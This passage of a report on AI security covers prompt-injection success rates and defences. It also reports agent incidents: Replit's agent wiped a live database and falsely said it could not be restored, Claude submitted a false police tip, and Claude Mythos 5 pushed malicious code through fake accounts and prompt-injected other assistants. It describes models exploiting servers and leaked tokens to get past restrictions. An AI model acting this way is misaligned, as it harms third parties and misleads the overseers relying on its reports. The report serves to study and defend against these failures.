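| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% → 34.1% | 40 → 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% → 18.2% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% → 15.8% | 36 → 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on three of the four models, but they fully protected hardly any scenario. They would seriously hinder an attacker who had only one attempt, but someone with 200 attempts would nearly always get through.

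Fable 5.1's result also suggests that a safeguard against malicious users can weaken the protection of honest ones. To prevent people from misusing the model for hacking, Anthropic uses a classifier that sends some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in this test went there. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison is not clean, though, because the classifier chose which requests each model received.

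Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually do not know how their target has set up its system, and every failed attempt increases the risk of detection. These obstacles give fair protection to an organisation with an unusual set-up, but less to one using a standard product, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it.

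Results also vary between kinds of work. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a programming environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. By September the pattern had reversed, with Fable 5.1 failing in only 2 of 14 screen-control scenarios while the new attacker succeeded in nearly all the programming ones. The earlier 0% result therefore applied only to the attacker used in that test.

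With all its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 also resisted every attack in 110 web-browsing scenarios, but Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the new one.

### Limiting what the model can reach

Willison argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough. Parameterised queries stop database injection completely when programmers apply them correctly, and he argues that nobody's databases would be safe if the queries worked only 99% of the time. David C sees no equivalent fix for language models, so he recommends limiting the damage. He says developers should assume that an attacker may take control of the model, and should use ordinary software with fixed rules to restrict what the model can do. He also endorses a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than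 the person whose text it is processing.

A police force might have an assistant that reads tips from the public, searches case files and emails officers. Under this principle, the assistant could not open a case file while reading a tip, because the sender could not open one either. It could instead fill in a form with a date, a district and a type of offence, choosing the last two from fixed lists. A separate program would then use the form to search the case files. An instruction hidden in the tip could not reach that program, because no field accepts free text.

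But the form also leaves out useful information. If the tip mentions a suspect's nickname, the form has no field for it, so an officer has to read the tip and run the search. Restricting what an office assistant can read has a similar drawback. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some situations, which restores a security boundary but may cause Copilot to miss relevant information. For example, an employee who asked for a summary of negotiations with a supplier would get only one side of the correspondence.

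Fixed rules can have gaps too. Two of the safeguards that EchoLeak bypassed, the link filter and the image rule, were fixed rules. But once programmers find a gap in a fixed rule, they can close it and test that it stays closed. A model that has learned to resist one wording of a malicious instruction may still follow another, which is why David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. He also recommends recording failed attempts to use tools, because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

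Restricting a model's tools does not stop an attacker from manipulating the text it writes. A false tip could contain an instruction to rate it as urgent or to describe its sender as reliable, and the assistant could do either without opening any files. In intelligence work, a distorted summary may be all that an attacker wants. To guard against this, an organisation still depends on the model's training and on someone reading the original. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. By that test, it would be hard to justify an assistant that reads messages from a hostile state and also has access to the names of informants.

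## What damage can an AI agent do when nobody is attacking it?

An agent that can send messages and change files can do damage even if no attacker has planted instructions for it to read. For example, it could delete the wrong records before anyone notices.

Some of this damage is reversible. A company can restore deleted records from a backup, but it cannot take back an email that a stranger has read. Agents also take many steps between human checks. If an agent made a harmful mistake in one step out of a thousand, and the mistakes were independent, about 18% of its 200-step tasks would include at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

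The same causes recur in the known cases. An agent may misread its goal, for example by taking "clean up this folder" as permission to empty it. It may have wider permissions than its task needs, so that a mistake affects systems unrelated to the request. It may also mistake a live system for a test environment, where breaking things would do no harm.

### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the US company Replit and posting about it daily on social media. On about the ninth day, the agent ran a command that wiped his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

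The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. This was false, and he recovered the records with Replit's rollback feature. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost them for good.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates an account of its own behaviour in the same way as any other text. Replit's remedies are more informative. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began to separate the databases that agents use during development from the live ones. It also worked on a mode that let the agent plan without changing anything. Lemkin had banned changes only in the conversation, so the agent's permissions still allowed it to delete everything.

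### The false tip in Philadelphia

The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police came from an automated test at Anthropic. On 18 July 2026, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which has a form for tips from the public.

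Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the incident. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of the perpetrator. It asked the police to get in touch, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

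The instructions left the model to judge whether a false tip counted as destructive. Most forms on randomly selected pages are probably search boxes and newsletter sign-ups, so whoever wrote the rules may not have considered a police tip form. Lists of forbidden actions usually have gaps like this one.

The spam filter stopped the tip, so detectives spent no time on it. The police saw no sign that anyone had breached their systems. But the filter may have caught the tip only because it was vague and anonymous, and a more detailed made-up tip might have got through.

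Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October, according to the department, or 8 October, according to the company. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Faster notification would have saved at most nine of the 81 days between the tip and 7 October. The other 72 passed before Anthropic discovered the submission, so the main failure was in monitoring.

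Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. The tip's blandness fits that explanation, but it would still have misled a detective who received it.

Anthropic disclosed the tip and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. For example, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The Philadelphia tip fits this description poorly because no restriction blocked Claude.

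### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The most serious of the three cases happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests whether new models could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

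In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people trust. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried prompt injection on other AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm. Unusual data transfers led AISI's security team to discover the activity on 28 July, and the team contained it within about an hour.

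During the run, the model called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access to find out whether this was an honest mistake. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm.

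After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but even after sixteen it still attacked in every run. Evidence of harm had therefore changed the model's answers but not its actions. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), which is still far too many for an unambiguous order. Järviniemi and colleagues note, however, that such an order would normally come from the user or the system prompt, not from the agent's own summary.

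Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who used Claude as an assistant could have the same file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

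Mythos 5 made such arguments most often, but six of the seven models in the replays, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. Its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which may partly explain its restraint.

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside the institute's findings. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether newer models are restrained because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. If awareness explains it, a newer model might behave worse when it has no reason to suspect a test.

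### When a test is connected to the real world

AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, but Anthropic had already found four incidents in which a misconfiguration left a connection open. In these incidents, Anthropic's models attacked real systems during security exercises, although the prompt had said they had no internet access.

Some of these attacks succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python registry PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

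On 30 July, Anthropic said that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because of the false information in their prompts. In September, it withdrew part of this explanation, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when the company showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding task.

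Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but wrongly treated it as an authorised target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented that incident, but would have been a less reliable fix for Mythos 5.

### Does "unintended" still fit?

The harm in these cases counts as unintended because no developer, operator or user meant to cause it. AISI wanted an attack on a simulated network, not on a stranger's software project. Someone may still be at fault. AISI, for example, chose to combine internet access with weakened safeguards.

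"Unintended" suggests an accident, such as mistaking a Disney film for testimony. Creating fake accounts to win an argument seems closer to what Shah and colleagues call misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly does harm. Whether Mythos 5 acted knowingly depends on what one accepts as evidence. It could state that the attack would hurt a real person, and in Anthropic's incident it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that outside observers would not see its answers.

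A model's answer to a direct question may not show what influenced it during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have carried over better to answering questions than to carrying out such tasks. Anthropic measured activity inside the network and found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The company also found no sign in its four incidents that the model had a goal beyond completing the exercise.

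When Mythos 5 failed to register an account on PyPI, it tried other methods until one worked, which an ordinary software fault would not do. An organisation that uses such an agent therefore needs the kind of defences it would build against an intruder, even though the people involved intend no harm. The Replit deletion and the Philadelphia tip provide much less evidence of misalignment, and simpler limits would probably have prevented both.

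### How often do agents exceed their instructions?

The available measurements count different things. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had 9 bad runs in 43 attempts at AISI. The other models combined had one bad run in 79 attempts. Anthropic also simulated a misconfigured exercise and measured how often models took a severely harmful action.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior* and an analysis by Failure First give results from a test of destructive actions on live production systems. Both are secondary accounts of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview.

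| What the test or monitor counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI runs with unsanctioned action | Claude Mythos 5 | 21% |
| AISI runs with unsanctioned action | All other models together | 1% |
| Severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation | Claude Mythos 5 | about 80% |
| Severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | about 30% |
| Failures in the destructive-action test | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
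| Failures in the destructive-action test | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| Failures in the destructive-action test | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |
| Responses in which monitoring found a model circumventing restrictions | Claude Mythos Preview | under 0.01% |

The high figures come from exercises in which models were told to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so their 30% figure may overstate the danger on real systems. But AISI's incident shows that a model can also state this when its environment is real, and the institute still recommends treating such results as important evidence.

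The lowest figure, 0.01%, is a rate per response, and an agent may produce hundreds of responses in one task. If circumventions were spread evenly, up to 5% of tasks with 500 responses would include one. They probably cluster, which would make the share of tasks lower.

A good score on one test does not rule out trouble elsewhere. Mythos Preview failed the destructive-action test only 0.8% of the time, yet it ran commands on the university's server. Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not indicate misalignment as severe as that in its four incidents. It had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

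### Limits on what agents can do

The easiest protection is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. A coding agent that can reach only a copy of a database cannot delete the original. Limiting permissions is less effective if an agent can find new ones. Bot Mutiny describes another of Anthropic's cases, in which a local government had left valid access tokens in the settings file of its online property map. Mythos 5 came across them and used them to query the map's server directly. Website owners can prevent this by keeping tokens out of public files, but an agent's owner cannot rely on every website to do so. A separate program that blocks requests to unapproved addresses would help, but it would also block some useful requests.

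Making actions reversible limits the damage from mistakes that aren't prevented. An agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, and the operator can keep backups that the agent cannot change. Lemkin's case shows why people should know how to restore the data without asking the agent. Backups don't help once someone has read a message or a password has leaked.

Approval beforehand is therefore more useful for contact with outsiders. Requiring a person to approve every form before the software submits it would have stopped the Philadelphia tip. It would also have slowed a test designed to run automatically on random pages, and someone facing hundreds of harmless forms might stop reading them. A company could require approval only for sensitive sites, but it would then have to anticipate which sites are sensitive, which was already a problem with Anthropic's instructions.

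Letting the agent decide when to ask for approval is less reliable. OpenAI's approval policy greatly reduced unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol, but did little to stop GPT-6 Astra from sending private data to the wrong person. An agent that has wrongly concluded that its targets are fictional would have even less reason to ask.

Strict limits are easiest to impose on dangerous tests, because these can often run without the internet. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, and is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if its environments had been isolated as planned. It had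 thought they were isolated, so testers should also check for an internet connection before each run.

Isolation makes tests less realistic, so they may miss behaviour that appears only on the open internet. It also can't protect customers whose agents need the internet to book travel or answer email, so they depend partly on monitoring. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. AISI's team had noticed data leaving its systems, a sign that did not depend on the model's explanation.

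## Can people catch the errors before they do harm?

Most safeguards for language models in security work end with a person checking the output. An officer signs the drafted report, a programmer approves the code, and an operator confirms what an agent is about to do. But people tend to check a machine's output less than they should, which is known as automation bias.

### Why people miss errors

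Readers can often recognise a careless human report by its clumsy wording or contradictions, but a language model's errors appear in fluent text without these signs. Errors may also be rare. If one output in fifty is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time and may not learn of a missed error for weeks. Time pressure further discourages checking, because comparing an output with the original recording or code can take many minutes, while approving it takes a second.

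Reviewers may also notice a weakness without acting on it, like the police supervisors who rated AI-assisted reports lower but approved them just as often.

In an invented example, an agency produces 1,000 outputs a month and then raises this to 10,000 without hiring more reviewers.

| Situation | Outputs | Wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original volume | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 80% | 4 |
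| Ten times the volume | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 50% | 100 |
| Ten times the volume, more accurate model | 10,000 | 20 (0.2%) | 50% | 10 |

In the second row, volume rises tenfold, but undetected errors rise 25-fold, from 4 to 100. To keep them at 4, reviewers would have to catch 98% of errors while spending a tenth as long on each output. A more accurate model makes up for much of the weaker checking. But with only one error in 500 outputs, reviewers would have even less reason to expect one, so they might catch fewer than half.

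### Programmers who trusted their assistant

An early experiment tested whether programmers notice insecure suggestions. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks in which it was easy to make security mistakes. They randomly assigned people to work with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, a model older than ChatGPT. In the final sample, 33 people had the assistant and 14 did not. Everyone could search the web.

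| Task | Secure answers with assistant | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a name to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in C, gave mixed results. On all five tasks, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure than those without it. Greater trust in the assistant was also associated with less secure answers. On the folder task, assistant users whose answers were insecure rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 among those whose answers were secure.

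Some participants checked whether the code worked, but not whether it was secure. One added a missing line, wrote tests, and submitted the program when they passed, although it was insecure. Another participant said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

The evidence that the assistant made the code less secure is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Some differences on individual tasks were statistically significant, but when Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and allowed for experience, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a milder result from Sandoval and colleagues, whose participants wrote C code and produced 10% more security bugs with an assistant than without. The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, since Perry and colleagues also found no clear effect in C.

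Both experiments used early assistants, so they are weak evidence of how secure AI-written code is today. Developers may still be overconfident about it. Surikov cites work by Ji and colleagues, who report that developers skip critical review and rate AI-written code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary.

### What happened when output doubled

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

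The volume of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often, leaving written comments on 21% of changes, down from about 39%. These figures imply that the number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11).

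Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it provides very little information about security. Developers revert a change when somebody notices a problem, and a missing permission check, like the one on the invoice page, may go unnoticed until someone abuses it. He and colleagues did not measure vulnerabilities or security incidents, and they write that they "cannot rule out quality costs".

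They also found some evidence against automation bias. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The reviewers apparently did not trust AI code more than other code, but they had too much of both to review.

Open-source projects show a similar pressure, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories from 224 organisations. Human review was less common for changes with traceable AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who automate most heavily, the review rate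 fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI cannot explain all of their low rate, because it was already low before agents were in use.

### How false reports overwhelmed curl

Reviewers can also receive large amounts of output from strangers. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations, had paid for vulnerability reports since 2019 and had found and fixed 81 real security problems this way. Then people began sending them reports that language models had invented.

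Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", and that by early July only about 5% of all reports had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. His slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine one fabricated report, which attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened. The report took its sender almost no effort, but a maintainer had to investigate it before dismissing it.

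LWN, a news site about free software, describes what Stenberg tried. He began asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming worked only partly. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne, the platform that handled them. GitHub, the alternative, did not work well enough, so curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

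By then the reports had improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that about 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement than curl's decision to stop paying for reports.

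Better reports did not reduce the work for curl's maintainers. In mid-2025, the project received about two reports a week, and roughly one every ten weeks identified a genuine vulnerability. By May 2026 it received more than one report a day, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). At a 15% rate, that means about one genuine vulnerability a week. The maintainers had to read fewer reports for each genuine vulnerability, but at least three times as many overall. Each report can take hours or days to assess, and a detailed, plausible one takes longer than an obvious fabrication.

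In October 2026, the curl project received about ten vulnerability reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that from 26 October people should post low- and medium-severity reports publicly, so that more volunteers could help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read those reports before a fix is ready. Stenberg accepted this risk for minor flaws because the maintainers were "brought to the brink".

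The next test came from Anthropic, whose scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but usually overstated it. The curl team confirmed fewer vulnerabilities partly because it had recently raised its standard for what counts as one. One finding was completely wrong. It described the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have added the vulnerability it warned about, which is why somebody still has to read every finding.

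Stenberg reported on 5 December in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026) that Anthropic had sent another 25 low-severity findings. The team postponed them until after its next release, for which it already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce.

### Audits that found serious flaws

Maintainers put up with this load because some of the findings are serious. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Stenberg, already busy with curl's reports, wrote in the 24 October issue of *Daniel's week* (2026) that he had to upgrade PHP on his blog that week.

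In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) also rejects the advice to ignore anything that AI helped to produce. He estimates that every one of the hundreds of reports curl received in the preceding months had some AI involvement, and a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it. Human review makes these tools useful here because it turns a mixture of serious flaws, trivial bugs and mistakes into a list of things to fix.

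### Errors in threat intelligence

Cyber defenders also use language models to read threat-intelligence reports, which describe who carried out an attack and how. Earlier papers had reported high accuracy at this task, but on texts of roughly 20 to 100 words. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 extracted the main facts from 350 real reports that averaged about 3,000 words. Precision is the share of extracted items that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the model found.

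| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the attacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Vulnerabilities the group exploited | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Method of attack | 53–68% | 74–83% |

A defender who relied on the models would thus miss at least a tenth of the exploited vulnerabilities, and about three in ten of those the models listed would be wrong. Without a report to read, the models did much worse, recalling at most 17% of the vulnerabilities a named group had exploited.

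Mezzi and colleagues also call the models inconsistent, but their evidence for this is weaker. They repeated each extraction ten times, and the confidence intervals for the scores were at most two percentage points wide. Scores can stay this stable even if a model finds different vulnerabilities on different runs. The problem with confidence was clearer in GPT-4o, the only model they could test for it, whose confidence levels for vulnerabilities differed from its accuracy by 28 percentage points on average.

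Newer models have not solved this. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol on the same collection. The models found most of the correct items, but according to the answer key, the attackers in the incident had exploited only about 6% to 7% of the vulnerabilities the models listed. The scoring was much stricter than in the earlier study and the key omitted some relevant items, so the figures do not show that newer models perform worse.

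Only about 1% of the mistakes Qian analysed were inventions. About two-thirds were real names or vulnerabilities that the report mentioned as background, for example because another group had used them in an earlier attack. An analyst who checked only whether a vulnerability appeared in the report would have approved more than 99% of the wrong ones. Qian used other language models, not people, to classify the mistakes, so the exact shares are uncertain.

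The models' stated confidence didn't help either, as it averaged 80% or more even where most answers were wrong. Asking five times and favouring the answers that recurred worked better. For DeepSeek, the 30% of group names that recurred most often were right 50% of the time, compared with 32% overall. But when Qian added one false sentence to a report, the models changed their high-confidence judgements in at least 43 of 45 cases. Qian concludes that confidence can help an analyst decide what to read first, but is not a substitute for reading.

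Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has nothing on the page to question. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 pick out signs of an attack from raw technical records. The models separated malicious from harmless activity better than fixed rules did, but found only a fraction of the signs. An analyst would have to go through the records again to find the rest, which is the work the model was supposed to save. The paper also surveyed 18 people who produce threat intelligence at five organisations. Only three used language models for it, and the group doubted AI's reliability, so these specialists at least do not seem inclined to trust it blindly.

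### Better ways to check

Checking an output against its source, such as a recording, works better than rereading it, because an error that reads smoothly will still not match the source. In threat intelligence, the analyst has to check whether the source report states that these attackers used this vulnerability, not just whether it mentions both. In software, AI can make checking easier. Stenberg says that recent reports to curl often include a good demonstration that triggers the problem, which a maintainer can run. Running one would quickly have exposed the made-up crashes in earlier reports, though it does not settle whether a bug is a security risk.

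An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Suppose an agency adds 50 false details to a month's summaries and its reviewers catch 30. Their catch rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. If they also caught 12 real errors, there were probably about 20 in total, so they probably missed about 8. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The planted errors have to be as subtle as real ones, unlike the nonsensical sentence that Draft One can insert into a police report. Someone also has to remove any planted errors the reviewers miss, or the test will put false information on file.

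Independent tools help most when they miss different errors than people do. In the first row of the invented example, the reviewers missed 4 errors. A tool that also caught 80% of errors would leave about one of those 4 if its misses were unrelated to theirs, but all 4 if it missed the same errors. Kadam found that when developers improve code against a single automatic measure, the code can do well on that measure without satisfying human reviewers. Developers therefore have reason to reserve one tool for the final check.

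Reviewers also need enough time. To protect their time, curl allows each contributor only two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl also asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated text, which shifts some of the work back to the person reporting the problem. Companies that want the extra output from AI are less likely to limit it. He et al. suggest that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and set targets for how thoroughly people review the rest. For example, a company might let a spelling correction through automatically but require a written review for any change to its login page.

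## How do unintended harms compare with deliberate misuse?

Human review works best when everyone involved wants the output to be right. An officer who signed a mistaken report will usually correct it once a colleague points out the mistake, but one who wants the false version on file will try to get it through review.

The table compares deliberate misuse with harm that has no adversary. Nobody has reliable figures for frequency or severity, so those entries are judgements.

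| | Unintended harm | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Probably high, because any honest use can go wrong | Probably lower, but it rose sharply in autumn 2026 |
| Severity per event | Usually small, occasionally serious | Varies widely, but attackers look for valuable targets |
| Spread | The same error can recur wherever people use the same model | Attackers repeat whatever works |
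| Ease of detection | Often hard, because the output looks normal | Mixed: a ransom demand is obvious, quiet theft is not |
| Who is responsible | Often the developer, the organisation and the user together | Mainly the attacker |
| Safeguards that work | More accurate models, checks against the source, narrow permissions | Refusals, monitoring of users, fast repair of flaws, narrow permissions |

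A single act of misuse is likely to do more damage than a single mistake, mainly because an attacker picks the target and can pick another if the first attempt fails. Nobody chooses where a mistake occurs, so most mistakes affect something unimportant. There are exceptions. For example, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project without anyone ordering it to, and the attack could have done more damage than most phishing emails.

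### Safeguards that help against only one of them

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Refusal doesn't help an honest user who gets a wrong answer, as with the frog report, and it can also cause unintended harm. If a model declines to explain a malicious program to a hospital technician who has just found it, the hospital loses time during an attack.

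More accurate models cause fewer accidents, but they can also be more useful to attackers. When models invented vulnerabilities in curl, they wasted the maintainers' time and would have wasted an attacker's too. Models that find real flaws are useful to both. Better language skills also help both legitimate users and criminals. The OECD, an international economic organisation, runs a monitor called *AIM* that collects AI incidents from the news. An entry from December 2026 describes criminals using AI to write convincing phishing emails in Hungarian. A model that writes poor Hungarian is less useful to those criminals, but it is also more likely to garble a Hungarian witness statement.

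Narrow permissions help against both kinds of harm. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI advises requiring a person's approval before any internal AI tool that reads outside text makes payments or changes records. The FBI recommends this limit because of prompt injection, but it would also have stopped Replit's agent from deleting Lemkin's database, even though no attacker was involved. The FBI also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that allow only specific tasks. If website owners had done this, Mythos 5 would have found fewer usable access tokens in public files. An organisation that doesn't know which kind of harm to expect could sensibly start by narrowing permissions.

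### Two allegations in one police force

Derbyshire Constabulary, in England, is the subject of two allegations about the use of AI in police work. Neither is proven.

One example is the allegation, mentioned earlier, that a UK police officer used AI to fabricate evidence. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reports that investigators are examining whether manipulated digital content entered several cases, which could amount to perverting the course of justice. The force has taken the officer off frontline duties.

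The other concerns Microsoft Copilot. The force approved it in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, provided officers entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. A senior detective allegedly entered such data anyway and used Copilot to make policy decisions, assess risks and justify decisions in criminal investigations. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), which relies on BBC reporting, says the force referred the matter to the police watchdog, the IOPC, in June 2026 after an internal review. The watchdog began its inquiry in August. The detective has received a gross misconduct notice, but the IOPC has made no finding.

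If someone did fabricate evidence, a more accurate model would not help, because it would produce better forgeries. The force would need a criminal investigation and a check on where each item of evidence came from. If a detective did let Copilot guide decisions, the detective may still have been trying to make good ones. Training, closer supervision and software that blocks personal data would then address the cause. Another written rule would probably add little, since the force already had one.

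People can also break a rule on purpose without wanting to cause harm. If the Copilot allegation is true, the breach was deliberate, but it was not necessarily deliberate misuse in the sense used here.

Intent matters much less to the people the police investigated. A false reason for suspecting someone does the same damage whether an officer invented it or got it from a model and trusted it, so somebody would have to re-examine the affected cases either way.

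### How the law treats intent

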